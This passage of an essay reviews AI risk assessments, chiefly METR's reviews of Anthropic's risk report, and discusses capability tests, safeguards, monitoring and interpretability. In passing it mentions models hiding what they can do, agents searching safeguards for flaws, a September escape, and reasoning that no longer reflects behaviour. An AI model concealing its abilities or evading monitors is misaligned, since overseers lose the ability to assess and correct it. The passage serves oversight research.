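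Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

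Neither robustness nor interpretability research therefore provided the main reason to think these models were safe. A model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in that respect even if its filters are weak and nobody knows its motives. Capability tests can support the claim that a model can't do this, if the model isn't hiding what it can do. But the claim becomes weaker with each new model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-driven research was low for Anthropic's models as of mid-July, but also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

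Once developers can no longer argue that a model is incapable of catastrophic harm, they will have to rely more on safeguards or on evidence that the model wouldn't try to cause it. The priority for safeguards is to build layers of protection that keep working while an agent searches for flaws in them. OpenAI similarly concludes in its technical report that security controls need to be robust and independent of one another. Developers can test much of this protection without interpreting the model, and the September escape suggests that they should repeat the tests after every repair.

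Evidence about a model's intentions currently comes mostly from what it writes. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found that written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models do. Anthropic's interpretability team cited a similar concern that month as a reason for its new priorities. Tools for reading activations may have to supply some of this evidence instead, but they would first need a better track record on questions with known answers. Researchers could use the edited transcripts to build that record, by checking whether signs in the activations that a model regards its target as real help predict which reruns will stop.
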